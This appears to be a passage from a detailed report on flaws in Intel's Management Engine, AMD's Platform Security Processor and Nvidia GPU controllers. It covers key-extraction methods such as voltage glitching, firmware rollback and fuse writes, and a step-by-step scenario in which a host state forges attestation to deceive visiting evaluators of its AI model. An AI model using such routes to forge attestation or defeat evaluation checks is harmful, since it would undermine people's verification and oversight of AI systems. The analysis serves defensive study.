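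Setting the HAP bit did not remove the flaw, because BUP runs before the bit takes effect, and the researchers warn in their slides that "HAP is no cure-all". Intel's advisory places the overflows in the "kernel", while the faulty code that Ermolov and Goryachy published comes from BUP. The difference hardly matters to owners, because the kernel also runs before the bit takes effect.

An attacker first had to change the ME's part of the flash chip. Someone with physical access to the computer could do this with an inexpensive device. Software could do it only if the computer's maker had left the flash unprotected or there was another weakness to exploit. Ermolov and Goryachy thought a remote attack was possible under one unlikely combination of conditions: AMT was on, the attacker had its password or could use the login flaw, and the start-up firmware allowed remote changes to the flash and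 had a blank or known password. Apple's computers had a separate weakness that made the ME flaw exploitable, according to the news blog Firmware Security, and Apple fixed it in 2018.

Intel (2017) gave the most serious of these flaws a score of 8.2. The flaws affected PCs with sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors, some low-power chips and, this time, servers with several families of Xeon processors. According to Intel, an attacker could impersonate the ME, which undermines attestations that depend on it, and could run code unseen by the user or the operating system. Ermolov and Goryachy used the flaw to copy the boot ROM, bypass Boot Guard, turn on a hardware debugging interface for the ME and switch on AMT on machines sold without it. Neither they nor Intel reported any attacks that used it.

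In response to the researchers' report, Intel had reviewed all of the ME firmware and found more flaws. Two were in AMT and went back to version 6. An attacker could exploit one of these over a network, but only if they already had administrator access to AMT. Intel planned no fix for versions 6 and 7 because it no longer supported them.

Even the fix for current machines was incomplete, because the boot ROM did not prevent rollback. Anyone who could write to the flash chip could restore an old firmware version and exploit the flaw again. The update therefore stopped most software attacks but gave little protection against someone in physical possession of the machine.

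### A mistake in code that Intel cannot change

The boot ROM flaw, CVE-2019-0090, leaves the ME's internal memory briefly unprotected at startup. Many components in a chipset can read and write memory directly, without going through a processor, and a circuit inside the ME controls which of them can access its internal memory. On the affected chips, this circuit is off when the ME starts, and the boot ROM turns it on several hundred microseconds later (Intel, 2020). During that time, another component could read or change the ME's memory while the boot ROM is running, and so take control of the ME at the lowest level.

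Intel cannot update the boot ROM, and ordinary ME firmware loads too late to close the gap. Intel's workaround relies on the ME also restarting while the computer is in use, for instance when it wakes from a low-power state. On one affected chipset, the updated firmware blocks the other components before the ME goes to sleep or restarts, and unblocks them once the protective circuit is on. Here too, rolling back to older firmware removes the protection. In newer hardware, starting with the Ice Lake generation for PCs, the circuit is on from the beginning.

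According to SecurityWeek, Intel first heard of the flaw from a partner and published an advisory in May 2019. Positive Technologies found it independently and announced it in March 2020. TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn* reports a severity score of 7.1, lower than the other two, because an attacker needs local or physical access and considerable skill.

A successful attacker would get more than the score suggests. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* focuses on the chipset key, a secret unique to each chip from which the ME derives most of its other keys. With it, the company said, an attacker could decrypt data on the computer and forge the ME's attestation, so the attacker's machine could pass for the victim's. The company listed suppliers, contractors and employees among those with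 an opportunity to steal the key. Nobody could detect the theft, and the company said that no firmware update could fix the flaw.

Positive Technologies, however, described the danger of forged attestations as "not too bad for the time being" (quoted in jake, 2020, *Intel x86 Root of Trust*). The chip stores the chipset key in encrypted form, so an attacker would also need the hardware key that encrypts it. But a whole generation of chipsets shares the same hardware key, so extracting it once would weaken all of them. The company's later article *Last barrier destroyed* reports that a key of this kind was compromised.

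Intel replied that the attack worked only under limited conditions. Positive Technologies had tested a machine that had not gone through the final manufacturing step, which locks the chip's settings. That allowed the researchers to load their own firmware into the chipset's sensor controller and attack the ME from there. On a machine with locked settings, an attacker would first have to break into the sensor controller or another neighbouring component in some other way. Mark Ermolov told TechTarget that Intel's patch had closed the route through the sensor controller but that other routes would soon turn up. The June 2020 revision of Intel's paper describes one more, through a USB debugging connection on two low-power platforms.

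The two sides disagree less about the consequences than their tone suggests. Intel accepts in its paper that an attacker might gain control of the boot ROM, obtain the ME's attestation keys and load their own ME firmware. It also explains why such a break could be permanent. Intel can normally recover from a leak of attestation keys by revoking them and sending each machine a new one, which only updated firmware can receive. The boot ROM uses the chipset key and the firmware's version number to derive the key that protects this exchange. An attacker who has the chipset key could presumably derive the same key and obtain the new attestation key. Intel concedes that it can no longer carry out this recovery securely once the boot ROM is compromised.

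Intel's paper also shows which platforms could block a rollback to vulnerable firmware:

| Platform | 2017 unsigned-code flaws | Boot ROM flaw | Hardware protection against rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake and Kaby Lake PCs | Affected | Affected | None |
| Purley servers (first two Xeon Scalable generations) | Affected | Affected | None |
| Apollo Lake low-power chips | Affected | Affected | Only if the manufacturer turned it on |
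| Gemini Lake low-power chips | Not affected | Affected | Only if the manufacturer turned it on |
| PCs with ME version 12, such as Whiskey Lake | Not affected | Affected | Yes, if the start-up firmware supports it |
| Eagle Stream servers | Not affected | Not affected | Not stated |

Most platforms with the 2017 flaws could not block a rollback to older firmware, so in practice an attacker with physical access can still exploit those flaws after an update.

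### Whether Intel's enclaves depend on the ME

Intel has two enclave technologies. SGX protects part of a single program, and the newer TDX protects an entire virtual machine, which makes it more practical for large AI models. Intel's documents mostly indicate that neither has to trust the ME. If either did, each of these flaws could also have given attackers a way into its enclaves.

*Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, by Cen and Zhang, places SGX's security boundary at the edge of the processor package. The ME is normally outside that boundary, in the chipset. Enclaves also use separate attestation keys from the ME, so someone who can forge the ME's attestation cannot automatically forge an enclave's.

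SGX enclaves, however, have no reliable clock of their own and no counter that survives a restart. Programs that needed them, for example to limit how often someone could play a rented film, got them from the ME. Intel's 2020 paper lists these two services, on client machines (PCs rather than servers), as the only part of SGX affected by the boot ROM flaw. *TALUS* (Chakraborty, Schwarz and Bugiel, 2023) reports that the services were often unavailable in practice and that Intel has since deprecated them. Without a dependable counter, an enclave cannot reliably limit how many times someone runs it, which helps some attacks that rely on running it repeatedly.

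Intel has published a diagram of what a virtual machine under TDX must trust. The trusted side contains the processor hardware, the TDX module (the signed program that manages these virtual machines), some other Intel-signed code modules and the SGX enclave that signs attestations. The untrusted side includes the machine's administrator, its operating system, attached devices and "other platform firmware". The diagram does not name the ME, but the ME's firmware seems to belong in that last group.

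Other descriptions are broadly consistent with this. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, names the processor as the hardware root of trust for TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) gives the TDX module, its loaders and the processor hardware as examples of trusted components. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* more loosely counts "the Intel platform" as trusted, without saying whether that includes the chipset. The diagram is more specific and deserves more weight.

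None of these TDX documents describes a different boundary for client chips, and TDX is mainly a server technology. So on servers, Intel's published design does not rely on the ME to keep an enclave's contents secret. The ME can presumably still stop the machine, since neither SGX nor TDX protects against a loss of power.

Some of Intel's other statements are harder to reconcile with this. Hasarfaty (2019), in *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine*, calls the ME the "Root of Trust of the platform" and says that it loads "micro-code" into hardware engines in both the chipset and the CPU. SGX relies on the processor's microcode, the low-level code that carries out complex instructions. If the ME supplied that microcode, it would be inside SGX's trust boundary after all. Gehler and colleagues suggest a milder reading when they write that the ME checks and loads firmware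 for engines inside the main CPU and chipset, such as controllers for power, sound, cameras and sensors.

Even a power controller might matter, though, because a component that an enclave does not trust can still physically affect the processor running the enclave. Chakraborty and colleagues cite several attacks that broke SGX by lowering the processor's voltage until it made errors that attackers could exploit. Intel's papers on the ME do not discuss whether malicious firmware in one of these engines could do something similar.

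The ME's access to ordinary memory is disputed. According to Intel's 2020 paper, a feature called VT-d, which restricts direct memory access, can block a compromised ME if the system configures it properly. This helps an owner who worries about intruders, but it helps less in an AI test on a rival's premises, because the rival would control the configuration and the developer would have to rely on the enclave's encryption.

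### Root keys from low-power processors

On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted two SGX root keys from an Intel chip. According to Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, every processor that supports SGX contains both. The root provisioning key is the basis for proving to a remote party that the processor is genuine. The root sealing key protects data that an enclave stores outside itself. Ermolov said the two keys together are the root of trust for SGX.

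The chip belonged to the Gemini Lake family, which Intel sold in cheap PCs under names such as Celeron. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Ermolov bypassed the protection on internal debugging functions that Intel normally opens only to hardware developers under contract. heise judged a real attack unlikely.

Three days after the announcement, Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to a machine that lacked the latest updates and the recommended protection for its flash chip. It said they had used flaws it had already addressed, some of them dating back to 2017. Mithril Security, a company that builds products on enclaves, added that the extracted keys were still encrypted and therefore useless to an attacker, and that only processors at the end of their life had the weakness.

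On 31 March 2026, according to Intel (2026), a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key", which encrypts other keys, from a Gemini Lake machine. If this key protected the two root keys, the main argument for calling them useless no longer holds for this family of chips. Intel replied that the work seemed to extend research it had already addressed, and repeated its points about physical access and missing updates. According to a notice on its user forum, Intel also changed the information its attestation service provides for the affected model to refer to an updated security advisory.

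It is not clear how far the ME was to blame. Intel's 2020 tables list Gemini Lake as vulnerable to the boot ROM flaw and the later USB debugging route, but not to the 2017 unsigned-code flaws. The same paper lists unauthorised debugging among the possible consequences of a compromised ME. If Ermolov got in that way, he reached the keys central to SGX through a component outside its official boundary. Gemini Lake puts the processor and chipset functions on one chip, which may have made this easier than on a server, where they are separate.

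Nobody has shown the same extraction on the server processors that would run an AI test. Still, Intel's defence would not help much there. In the example of an AI developer and a foreign rival, the rival owns the machine and so has physical access to it. The rival could also deliberately keep old ME firmware on it. A TDX attestation reports version numbers for trusted components, but Intel's design does not count the ME as one, so the developer may be unable to tell from the report that the ME is out of date.

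A different worry is whether Intel itself has a copy of the sealing key. Intel says it generates the key at random during manufacturing, burns it into the chip and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. Customers who suspect Intel or its government have no way to confirm this.

### More recent flaws in the ME

Researchers and Intel keep finding flaws in the ME. GCVE's *CVE-2025-20037* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one that Intel disclosed in August 2025. The firmware checked something before using it, but an attacker could change it between the check and the use. The flaw could let someone who already had high privileges gain more. Intel rated its severity 7.2, and CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw the day after disclosure.

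An automated system gives the 2017 AMT login flaw a 92% chance of being exploited, but it gave the 2025 flaw about 0.1%. The newer flaw requires privileged local access and good timing, whereas the older one required only a network connection and an empty answer. One example cannot establish a trend, but it fits the extra defences Intel has added since version 12. The 2026 key extraction may be the more serious development for enclaves, even though it concerns old hardware.

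### Mistakes, or backdoors made to look like them

The AMT login flaw did much of what people fear from a backdoor. It gave remote control of business computers, including ones that were switched off, and was present in about nine years of products. But it would have been a poor design for a deliberate backdoor, because it let in anyone who sent an empty answer. Many of the companies that used AMT were American, so a US agency that planted the flaw would have exposed its own country's businesses to hostile agencies and criminals.

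A more careful designer would have made a backdoor depend on a secret, such as a signature from a private key, so that outsiders could not use it even if they found it. The empty answer required no secret, and Tenable quickly found it once Intel announced that there was a flaw.

Intel also has a more direct way in, since the ME will run any firmware that Intel signs. But someone would have to get that firmware onto the target's flash chip, and if the target found it, the signature would be strong evidence that Intel had approved it. A missing length check is already on every machine, and if anyone discovers it, the vendor can credibly call it a programming error. An agency that cared more about deniability than about keeping others out might accept such a flaw, at least while nobody else seemed to be using it.

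The two deeper flaws look less useful for large-scale spying. One normally requires changing the target's flash chip, and the other requires breaking into a neighbouring component and then attacking within a fraction of a millisecond. But they would suit someone who could handle a computer during delivery or repair, as intelligence agencies sometimes can. Ermolov himself called the boot ROM flaw an error and compared it to one in Apple's mobile devices. If another company made a similar mistake, there is less need for a special explanation of Intel's.

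These are all common kinds of mistake, so the flaws are weak evidence of intent. The code's history would be better evidence, but Intel keeps it private. It would show who wrote the login comparison, whether a reviewer questioned it, and whether an earlier version contained the missing check.

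## AMD's Platform Security Processor and the keys behind its attestation

AMD put its management processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), inside the trust boundary of its server enclaves, whereas Intel's published design keeps the Management Engine outside the boundary for Intel's enclaves. The PSP creates the keys that encrypt an AMD enclave, enforces the rules for using them and signs the attestation, so anyone who relies on the enclave must trust the PSP. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers published three ways to extract the secrets behind that signature, the latest of which needs only software.

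### The processor that creates the enclaves

AMD introduced the PSP in 2013. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it as a Cortex-A5, a small Arm-designed core on the same piece of silicon as the main cores. The PSP starts before the main cores and can access their memory, but they cannot read the PSP's own memory.

The PSP's boot ROM checks AMD's public key and signature before running a bootloader from the flash chip. The bootloader later loads the firmware that manages enclaves.

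AMD calls its enclave technology Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Each enclave is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can ordinarily read all their memory, and so can whoever controls it. Under SEV, the hypervisor has to go through the PSP to start a protected machine. The PSP generates a random key and loads it into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from memory. The controller uses this key, which the hypervisor never gets, to encrypt the virtual machine's private data before it leaves the chip.

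AMD extended this design twice. SEV-ES also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine pauses, and SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from altering the machine's memory or replacing it with an old copy. According to Singh's AMD slides, *SEV-SNP*, the first two generations of EPYC server processors support SEV and SEV-ES, and SEV-SNP support begins with the third, from 2021.

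In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treats the chip's hardware, the PSP and the virtual machine itself as "fully trusted". It assumes that everything else, including the hypervisor and the computer's start-up firmware, may be malicious. Much of SEV's protection therefore depends on the PSP. For example, SEV's debugging command gives the hypervisor an enclave's memory in readable form, but only if the enclave's owner has allowed debugging. Only the PSP's firmware enforces this condition, and in 2019 researchers installed a version of the firmware that ignored the owner's choice.

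### What the signature is supposed to prove

The PSP signs the enclave's attestation report. Besides the usual hash and firmware versions, the report contains 64 bytes that the enclave's software can choose. Those bytes often hold a hash of an encryption key created inside the enclave. An outsider can then encrypt data to that key, confident that only the enclave can read it.

AMD runs a public server that supplies a certificate for each chip's signing key. Each certificate traces back to AMD's root key for that chip's generation. Anyone who copies a chip's signing key can forge attestation reports that pass verification against its certificate.

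### A key that lasted as long as the chip

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied Naples, the first EPYC generation. In the original SEV, each chip derived its attestation key from a secret in its fuses, and the key stayed the same for the life of the chip. The researchers found a flaw in how the PSP's bootloader checked signatures on later firmware. They used it to load their own enclave firmware and copy the keys out of three chips. As proof, they signed the paper's title with an extracted key, and anyone can check that signature against AMD's certificate. An attacker would have to change the contents of the flash chip, either by hand or, on many boards, remotely with the maker's update tools.

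AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the PSP accepted any bootloader AMD had ever signed for that generation, so an attacker could reinstall the flawed one. AMD told the researchers that it could not update the boot ROM, although it could change a fuse setting so that chips would require a different signing key. That would have made the flawed versions useless. The researchers looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this.

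Customers could not solve the problem by requiring new firmware. The report included a version number, but the chip used the same key to sign for every version, so anyone who stole the key could claim any version. Someone could also buy one EPYC server, extract its key, and use it to pass off a different computer without SEV as a protected one. The paper gives the example of a cloud provider that charges for SEV but leaves it off to fit more customers onto each machine.

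Buhren and colleagues also gave the extracted keys to AMD so that it could revoke the keys' certificates, but revocation helps only when AMD learns that a key has been stolen.

### Tying the key to the firmware version

The 2019 paper proposed a design that could recover from a firmware flaw, and AMD adopted a similar one for SEV-SNP. Its new signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, depends on the firmware version. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues worked out the details from AMD's firmware.

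Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. Each piece of firmware has a security version between 0 and 255, which AMD can raise when it fixes a serious flaw. Leaving aside some details, the seed for version *v* is the root seed hashed 255 − *v* times:

| Firmware version | Number of hashes | Other seeds its holder can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0 (this is the root seed) | All |
| 20 | 235 | Versions 0 to 19 |
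| 10 | 245 | Versions 0 to 9 |

Someone with the seed for version 20 can hash it ten times to get the seed for version 10. To get from version 10 to version 20, they would have to reverse ten hashes, which is practically impossible with SHA-384, the hash function AMD uses. Whoever has the root seed can compute the seeds for all versions, including ones that AMD has not released yet.

Before any updatable code runs, the boot ROM reads the version number from the bootloader's signed header and calculates the seed for that version by hashing. It then blocks further reading of the fuses until the next power-off and passes on only derived values.

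If AMD finds a serious flaw in version 10 and releases version 11, a dishonest host can still load version 10 and exploit the flaw, but it gets only the seed for version 10. An outsider who insists on version 11 or later will reject any report the host signs with that seed, so the rollback should no longer fool them. In later versions of Intel's ME, by contrast, the chip itself can refuse old firmware.

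The actual calculation covers four components: the bootloader, the PSP's operating system, the enclave firmware and the main processor's microcode. Between components, the chip puts eight zero bytes in front of the seed and hashes it again. Without this separator, the key would depend only on the total number of hashes, so an old bootloader with new microcode could produce the same key as a new bootloader with old microcode.

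The order of the components matters as well. An attacker who controls an old bootloader can calculate valid keys for that bootloader combined with any version of the later components. A report that shows the latest microcode therefore provides little assurance if the bootloader is out of date.

### A drop in voltage at the right moment

The scheme works only if AMD chooses the version number in the header. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues got the boot ROM to accept a header they had written themselves.

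A voltage regulator on the motherboard powers the PSP. The researchers attached a small controller to the line that carries commands to the regulator, and lowered the voltage for an instant while the boot ROM was checking AMD's public key. Processors make errors when the voltage is too low, and occasionally the error caused the boot ROM to accept the researchers' key as AMD's. They could then sign their own bootloader, which they labelled version 255. Because of that version number, the boot ROM passed on the root seed without hashing it.

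With the best settings, only one or two attempts in a thousand succeeded, but the equipment restarted the computer automatically after each failure. The average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on a first-generation chip and 46.5 minutes on a third-generation one. The controller cost about $30, and a device for programming the flash chip cost about $12. The attack worked on all three EPYC generations then on the market, including Milan, the first with SEV-SNP.

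The paper concludes that a valid signature no longer proves that a report came from an authentic AMD system. An attacker can get a key from a chip bought for the purpose, without breaking into a guarded data centre. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues suggested mixing a hash of the firmware into the key instead of a version number. An attacker's own bootloader would then produce a useless key, whatever version number was in its header. But every minor update would also change the key, and a chip could no longer sign as an older version, which SEV-SNP allows for compatibility.

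### Extracting the root seed with software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root seed without special equipment. Both work at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. They tested an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, and changed the contents of its flash chip through the controller that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Their attack assumes full control of the host's software and firmware, which a server's operator normally has.

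The first half of Shen and Qin's attack, which they call MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the PSP. Early Milan firmware was encrypted, and AMD's signature covered the encrypted file but not the decrypted code that the PSP runs. Anyone who could change the decryption key could change the code without invalidating the signature. AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without giving technical details. It had also stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. But Milan does not block old bootloaders, so Shen and Qin could load one from before the fix.

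Up to this point, the version-bound keys worked as AMD intended. The researchers controlled the PSP, but they had only the seed for the lowest version and could not forge a report for current firmware.

The second half, BadFuse, exploits a design error in the fuses that hold the root seed. AMD had protected them against reading but not against writing. The chip burns fuses with a different circuit from the one that reads them, and the bootloader could still use the burning circuit on the secret fuses. Shen and Qin think AMD either left out the write protection or built it and left it switched off. AMD published part of the PSP's firmware source code in 2023, but it has not documented how the chip protects the root seed.

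Write access was enough to reveal the seed, and the paper gives two methods. One uses an undocumented feature that lets the fuses replace AMD's public key. Shen and Qin substituted their own key, signed firmware with version 255 and received the root seed, much as in the 2021 attack. For the other method, they changed parts of the seed and worked out its original value from the effect on the chip's keys, which depend on it. AMD had designed error checks that would have interfered, but they were disabled.

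The method that alters the seed presumably leaves the chip unable to sign reports that match AMD's certificates. But a forger has a copy of the original seed and can still sign matching reports on any computer.

### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 24 February, then extended the date to 12 May because the attack also affected some Threadripper PRO workstation processors. On 12 May, AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) described it as a legacy attack that AMD had mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on firmware released since then. This is accurate but not very reassuring, since the attacker may be the person who installs the firmware.

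The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a known flaw.

That reasoning overlooks the purpose of the version-bound keys, which are meant to stay secure even when an attacker controls old firmware. AMD's 2020 paper lists rollback to old PSP firmware among the threats that SEV-SNP addresses. On Milan, an attacker with that control can now obtain the root seed, so an outsider cannot tell from a report whether a chip is up to date or compromised. Asad and colleagues note that the initial flaw had a patch, but they still count the extraction as a real instance of the risk of relying on a single vendor.

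AMD may have had little to offer owners of existing chips, because most of the remedies Shen and Qin suggest, such as write protection for the seed's fuses, are changes to the hardware or the boot ROM.

MilanLaunchy also affects people who never use enclaves. A supplier or courier could put hidden code on the PSP of a Milan server or an affected workstation, and the machine would start normally. The paper recommends rewriting the flash chip with official firmware.

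### How far the problem extends to newer chips

Shen and Qin extracted the seed only on Milan. By their analysis, the next two generations do not have the MilanLaunchy flaw, because they also compare the decrypted firmware with a hash that AMD has signed. The three extractions therefore leave the EPYC line as follows:

| Generation | Main series | Attestation key | Published extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
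| Naples (Zen 1) | 7001 | Fixed for life | 2019, through a firmware flaw; 2021, by voltage fault |
| Rome (Zen 2) | 7002 | Fixed for life | 2021, by voltage fault |
| Milan (Zen 3) | 7003 | Tied to firmware version | 2021, by voltage fault; 2026, by software |
| Genoa (Zen 4) | 9004 | Tied to firmware version | None in these three papers |
| Turin (Zen 5) | 9005 | Tied to firmware version | None in these three papers |

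It is not known whether Genoa and Turin protect their fuses against writing. An attacker would first need another way to run code on the PSP, and researchers have found some. In May 2026 AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw, rated 8.5 out of 10 for severity, that could let an administrator of the host run code on the PSP in both generations. Three researchers at ETH Zurich had reported it, and AMD had sent fixes to computer manufacturers in November and December 2025. AMD tied these fixes to higher version numbers, so an outsider can reject reports from older firmware. This protection fails if someone uses the flawed firmware to reach the root seed.

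AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD-SB-3033, 2026) describes another way to run code on the PSP. The attack requires physical access and affects Milan, Genoa and Turin. AMD thanks Shen for the report. AMD published the bulletin on 11 August 2026, after releasing the main fixes in November and December 2025.

A flag in the attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix. On Milan, AMD did not raise the bootloader's version number in the same update, so an outsider who checks only that number may not notice that a machine lacks the fix. The flag is weaker evidence than a version number because the signing key does not depend on the flag, so anyone who already has the key can set the flag to either value.

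An attacker can sometimes get a false report without stealing any key. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes an attack from ETH Zurich that misconfigures the connections inside the processor. The researchers made a malicious virtual machine pass as a trusted one. They also turned on debugging after attestation, which let the hypervisor read the enclave's memory without the enclave detecting it. They confirmed the attack on Turin, the newest generation in the table. The attack became public in April 2026, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes from late 2025 for Milan, Genoa and Turin.

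An SEV enclave has to trust the main processor's microcode as well as the PSP. In February 2025, AMD disclosed in bulletin AMD-SB-3019 that Google researchers had found a faulty signature check on that microcode. A host administrator could have loaded malicious microcode and broken into an enclave. The flaw was in every EPYC generation from Naples to Turin. AMD fixed it with new microcode and, on some platforms, new enclave firmware. Customers can confirm the fix from the attestation report.

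Owners of older chips cannot count on such fixes. In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed a flaw in a debugging interface with a severity of 8.7. The company plans no fix for the older Naples and Rome chips, saying that they do not support SEV-SNP and that an attacker would gain nothing beyond the access needed to start the attack.

### Attacks that AMD does not promise to stop

AMD's 2020 paper lists the attacks that SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent. The host can always refuse to run the enclave, and it may be able to guess what program is running from patterns of memory use. The enclave's own software has to deal with some attacks that infer secrets from timing. The design protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but not against attacks on the memory connections while the machine is running. AMD describes those attacks as very complex and demanding.

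Asad and colleagues add voltage faults and opening up the chip to the list of excluded attacks. They also point out an odd consequence for cloud computing, where one company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company's software but depends on the company not tampering with the hardware. This makes some sense for a commercial cloud, because many employees may have administrator accounts but few could attach equipment to a server unobserved, and a company caught doing so would lose customers. A state that hosts a test of its own AI model isn't restrained in these ways and can take the server to a laboratory.

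AMD sometimes mitigates attacks that its threat model excludes. It called its late-2025 mitigation for code execution on the PSP an extra layer of defence, because the attack required physical access. It also added a start-up check against BadRAM, an attack in which memory modules report a false size, and the attestation report includes the result. But in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to release any mitigation for an attack by people with access to the motherboard, because its published threat model excludes such attacks.

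The 2021 voltage attack was already enough for a host state with a Milan server. The 2026 attack is more useful to hackers who take over someone else's server remotely, since they can now steal its root seed.

### What a host state could do to a visiting evaluator

Suppose evaluators visit another country to test the host state's AI model with secret questions, inside an enclave on the host's AMD server. But the host has already extracted the root seed of a Milan chip.

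1. The host sets up an ordinary virtual machine that it can read and change, and creates an encryption key for it.
2. It writes a report containing the hash of the software that both sides agreed on and the newest firmware version.
3. The evaluators send a one-time number to make sure the report is fresh. The host adds a combined hash of this number and its own encryption key, calculates the signing key for the newest version and signs the report.
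4. The evaluators download the chip's certificate from AMD. The signature is valid, and every value they check is correct.
5. They encrypt their questions with the host's key and send them.

The host can now read the questions, have a safer model answer them, or change the score. The evaluators would still receive a valid signature, even though the test was not run as described.

Evaluators can make this harder. They could refuse reports from Milan, since each generation has its own root key and a seed from a Milan chip cannot produce a valid report for Genoa or Turin. They could also buy the server themselves, record the chip's identity number and accept reports only from that chip. They would then have to refuse an alternative type of signing key that AMD offers to cloud providers, because it leaves the number out. This precaution still fails if the host gets enough time alone with the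 server to extract the seed. Revoking the certificate would not help until someone discovered the theft, and no one could detect it from the forged signatures, which look the same as real ones.

### AMD's own access to the keys

AMD could forge a report without any of these attacks. Its server supplies certificates for a given chip and combination of firmware versions. To certify the key for a new version, AMD needs the public half of that key, which nobody can derive from the seeds of older versions. AMD therefore presumably keeps each chip's root seed or something equivalent. Asad and colleagues state that AMD holds the seeds for the alternative keys used by cloud providers. Even without any seeds, AMD could use its root key to certify a signing key that never belonged to a chip.

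A US government order to AMD could thus be enough to produce a false report about a server anywhere in the world. The design gives AMD this capability, but none of the research on the PSP contains evidence that AMD has used it.

The unprotected fuses are not good evidence of intent either. Shen and Qin found that the bootloader's fuse-burning function served the ordinary purpose of letting computer makers lock a processor to their own firmware. The undocumented option to replace AMD's public key looks more suspicious, but it may be part of an arrangement AMD described to Buhren and colleagues in 2019, when it said it could use fuses to change the key that authenticates PSP firmware. An agency with AMD's cooperation would also have had little use for the error, since AMD could sign firmware with version 255 for the agency and the boot ROM would release the root seed.

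## Nvidia's GPU microcontrollers and confidential computing

An enclave on an Intel or AMD processor protects data in that processor's memory, but large AI models run mostly on GPUs. Nvidia therefore extended the enclave to the GPU, starting with its Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. It calls this confidential computing. Management processors inside the GPU start the chip, agree on encryption keys with the CPU's enclave and sign an attestation report.

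Nvidia has published little about how these processors work. The fullest outside account comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, who first published it in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version for a machine-learning conference.

### From Falcon cores to RISC-V

A GPU is almost a computer in its own right, with its own memory and firmware. The main processor communicates with it over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards. Controllers inside the GPU start it, regulate its power and switch it between programs. The GPU in the Nintendo Switch console, for example, has separate controllers for managing power and for switching between programs, according to hexkyz's (2021) study of the chip.

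For years Nvidia based these controllers on its own design, Falcon. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes a small core with separate memories for instructions and data, and a circuit that copies data between those memories and the rest of the machine. One GPU contains several Falcons. Newer GPUs may also have a core that uses RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, and can run Falcon code as well. Gu and colleagues describe the main management processors on Hopper as RISC-V microcontrollers. Nvidia's firmware for these processors is closed.

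Falcon firmware runs at one of three privilege levels. "Heavy secure" code can reach nearly everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature before it runs. "Light secure" and "non-secure" code have fewer rights, and normally only heavy secure code can load them. A flaw in heavy secure code can therefore give an attacker access to most of the GPU.

Games consoles gave outsiders an early reason to study Falcon. According to vbe0201, people who wanted to run their own software on the Switch needed a key derived at start-up by signed Falcon firmware, which they could not alter. hexkyz wrote that very little was known about Falcon, and had to piece together a description from scattered references in Nvidia's open-source projects and from other enthusiasts' work.

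### FSP, GSP and SEC2

Three of the processors matter most for enclaves:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's root of trust. It starts from ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the CPU, and checks the next piece of firmware.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the whole GPU. Its main firmware, the Resource Manager, carries out commands from the Nvidia driver on the CPU. In a confidential session the GSP also negotiates the encryption keys.
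- SEC2, the Secure Processor, checks and decrypts commands and data that arrive from the CPU, and wipes GPU memory after use. According to Nvidia's patents, it also switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report.

This division of labour is uncertain. Gu and colleagues point out that in a 2023 talk, Nvidia assigned confidential mode and attestation to the FSP, while in the patents both belong to SEC2. They think Nvidia moved the functions as the design developed, and that the difference does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

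That is reasonable for someone who already trusts the whole GPU, but less satisfactory for an inspector who wants to know which firmware guards the GPU's identity key. Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access this key, but they link the matching certificate to the GSP's boot ROM.

### How start-up changed after Ampere

On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the driver on the CPU had to extract firmware from the graphics card's flash memory and have SEC2 load a heavy-secure program called the Booter. SEC2's boot ROM checked the Booter's signature. The Booter then checked the GSP's management firmware and started it at the light-secure level.

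Hopper and Blackwell, the generation after it, need much less from the driver. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives this order:

1. The GPU gets power. The FSP runs its boot ROM and completes its own secure start.
2. The driver waits until the FSP is ready, then sends it a single message. The message says where in memory to find a small program, the FMC, and includes a hash, a public key and a signature for it.
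3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.
4. The FMC checks the GSP's management firmware and starts it.

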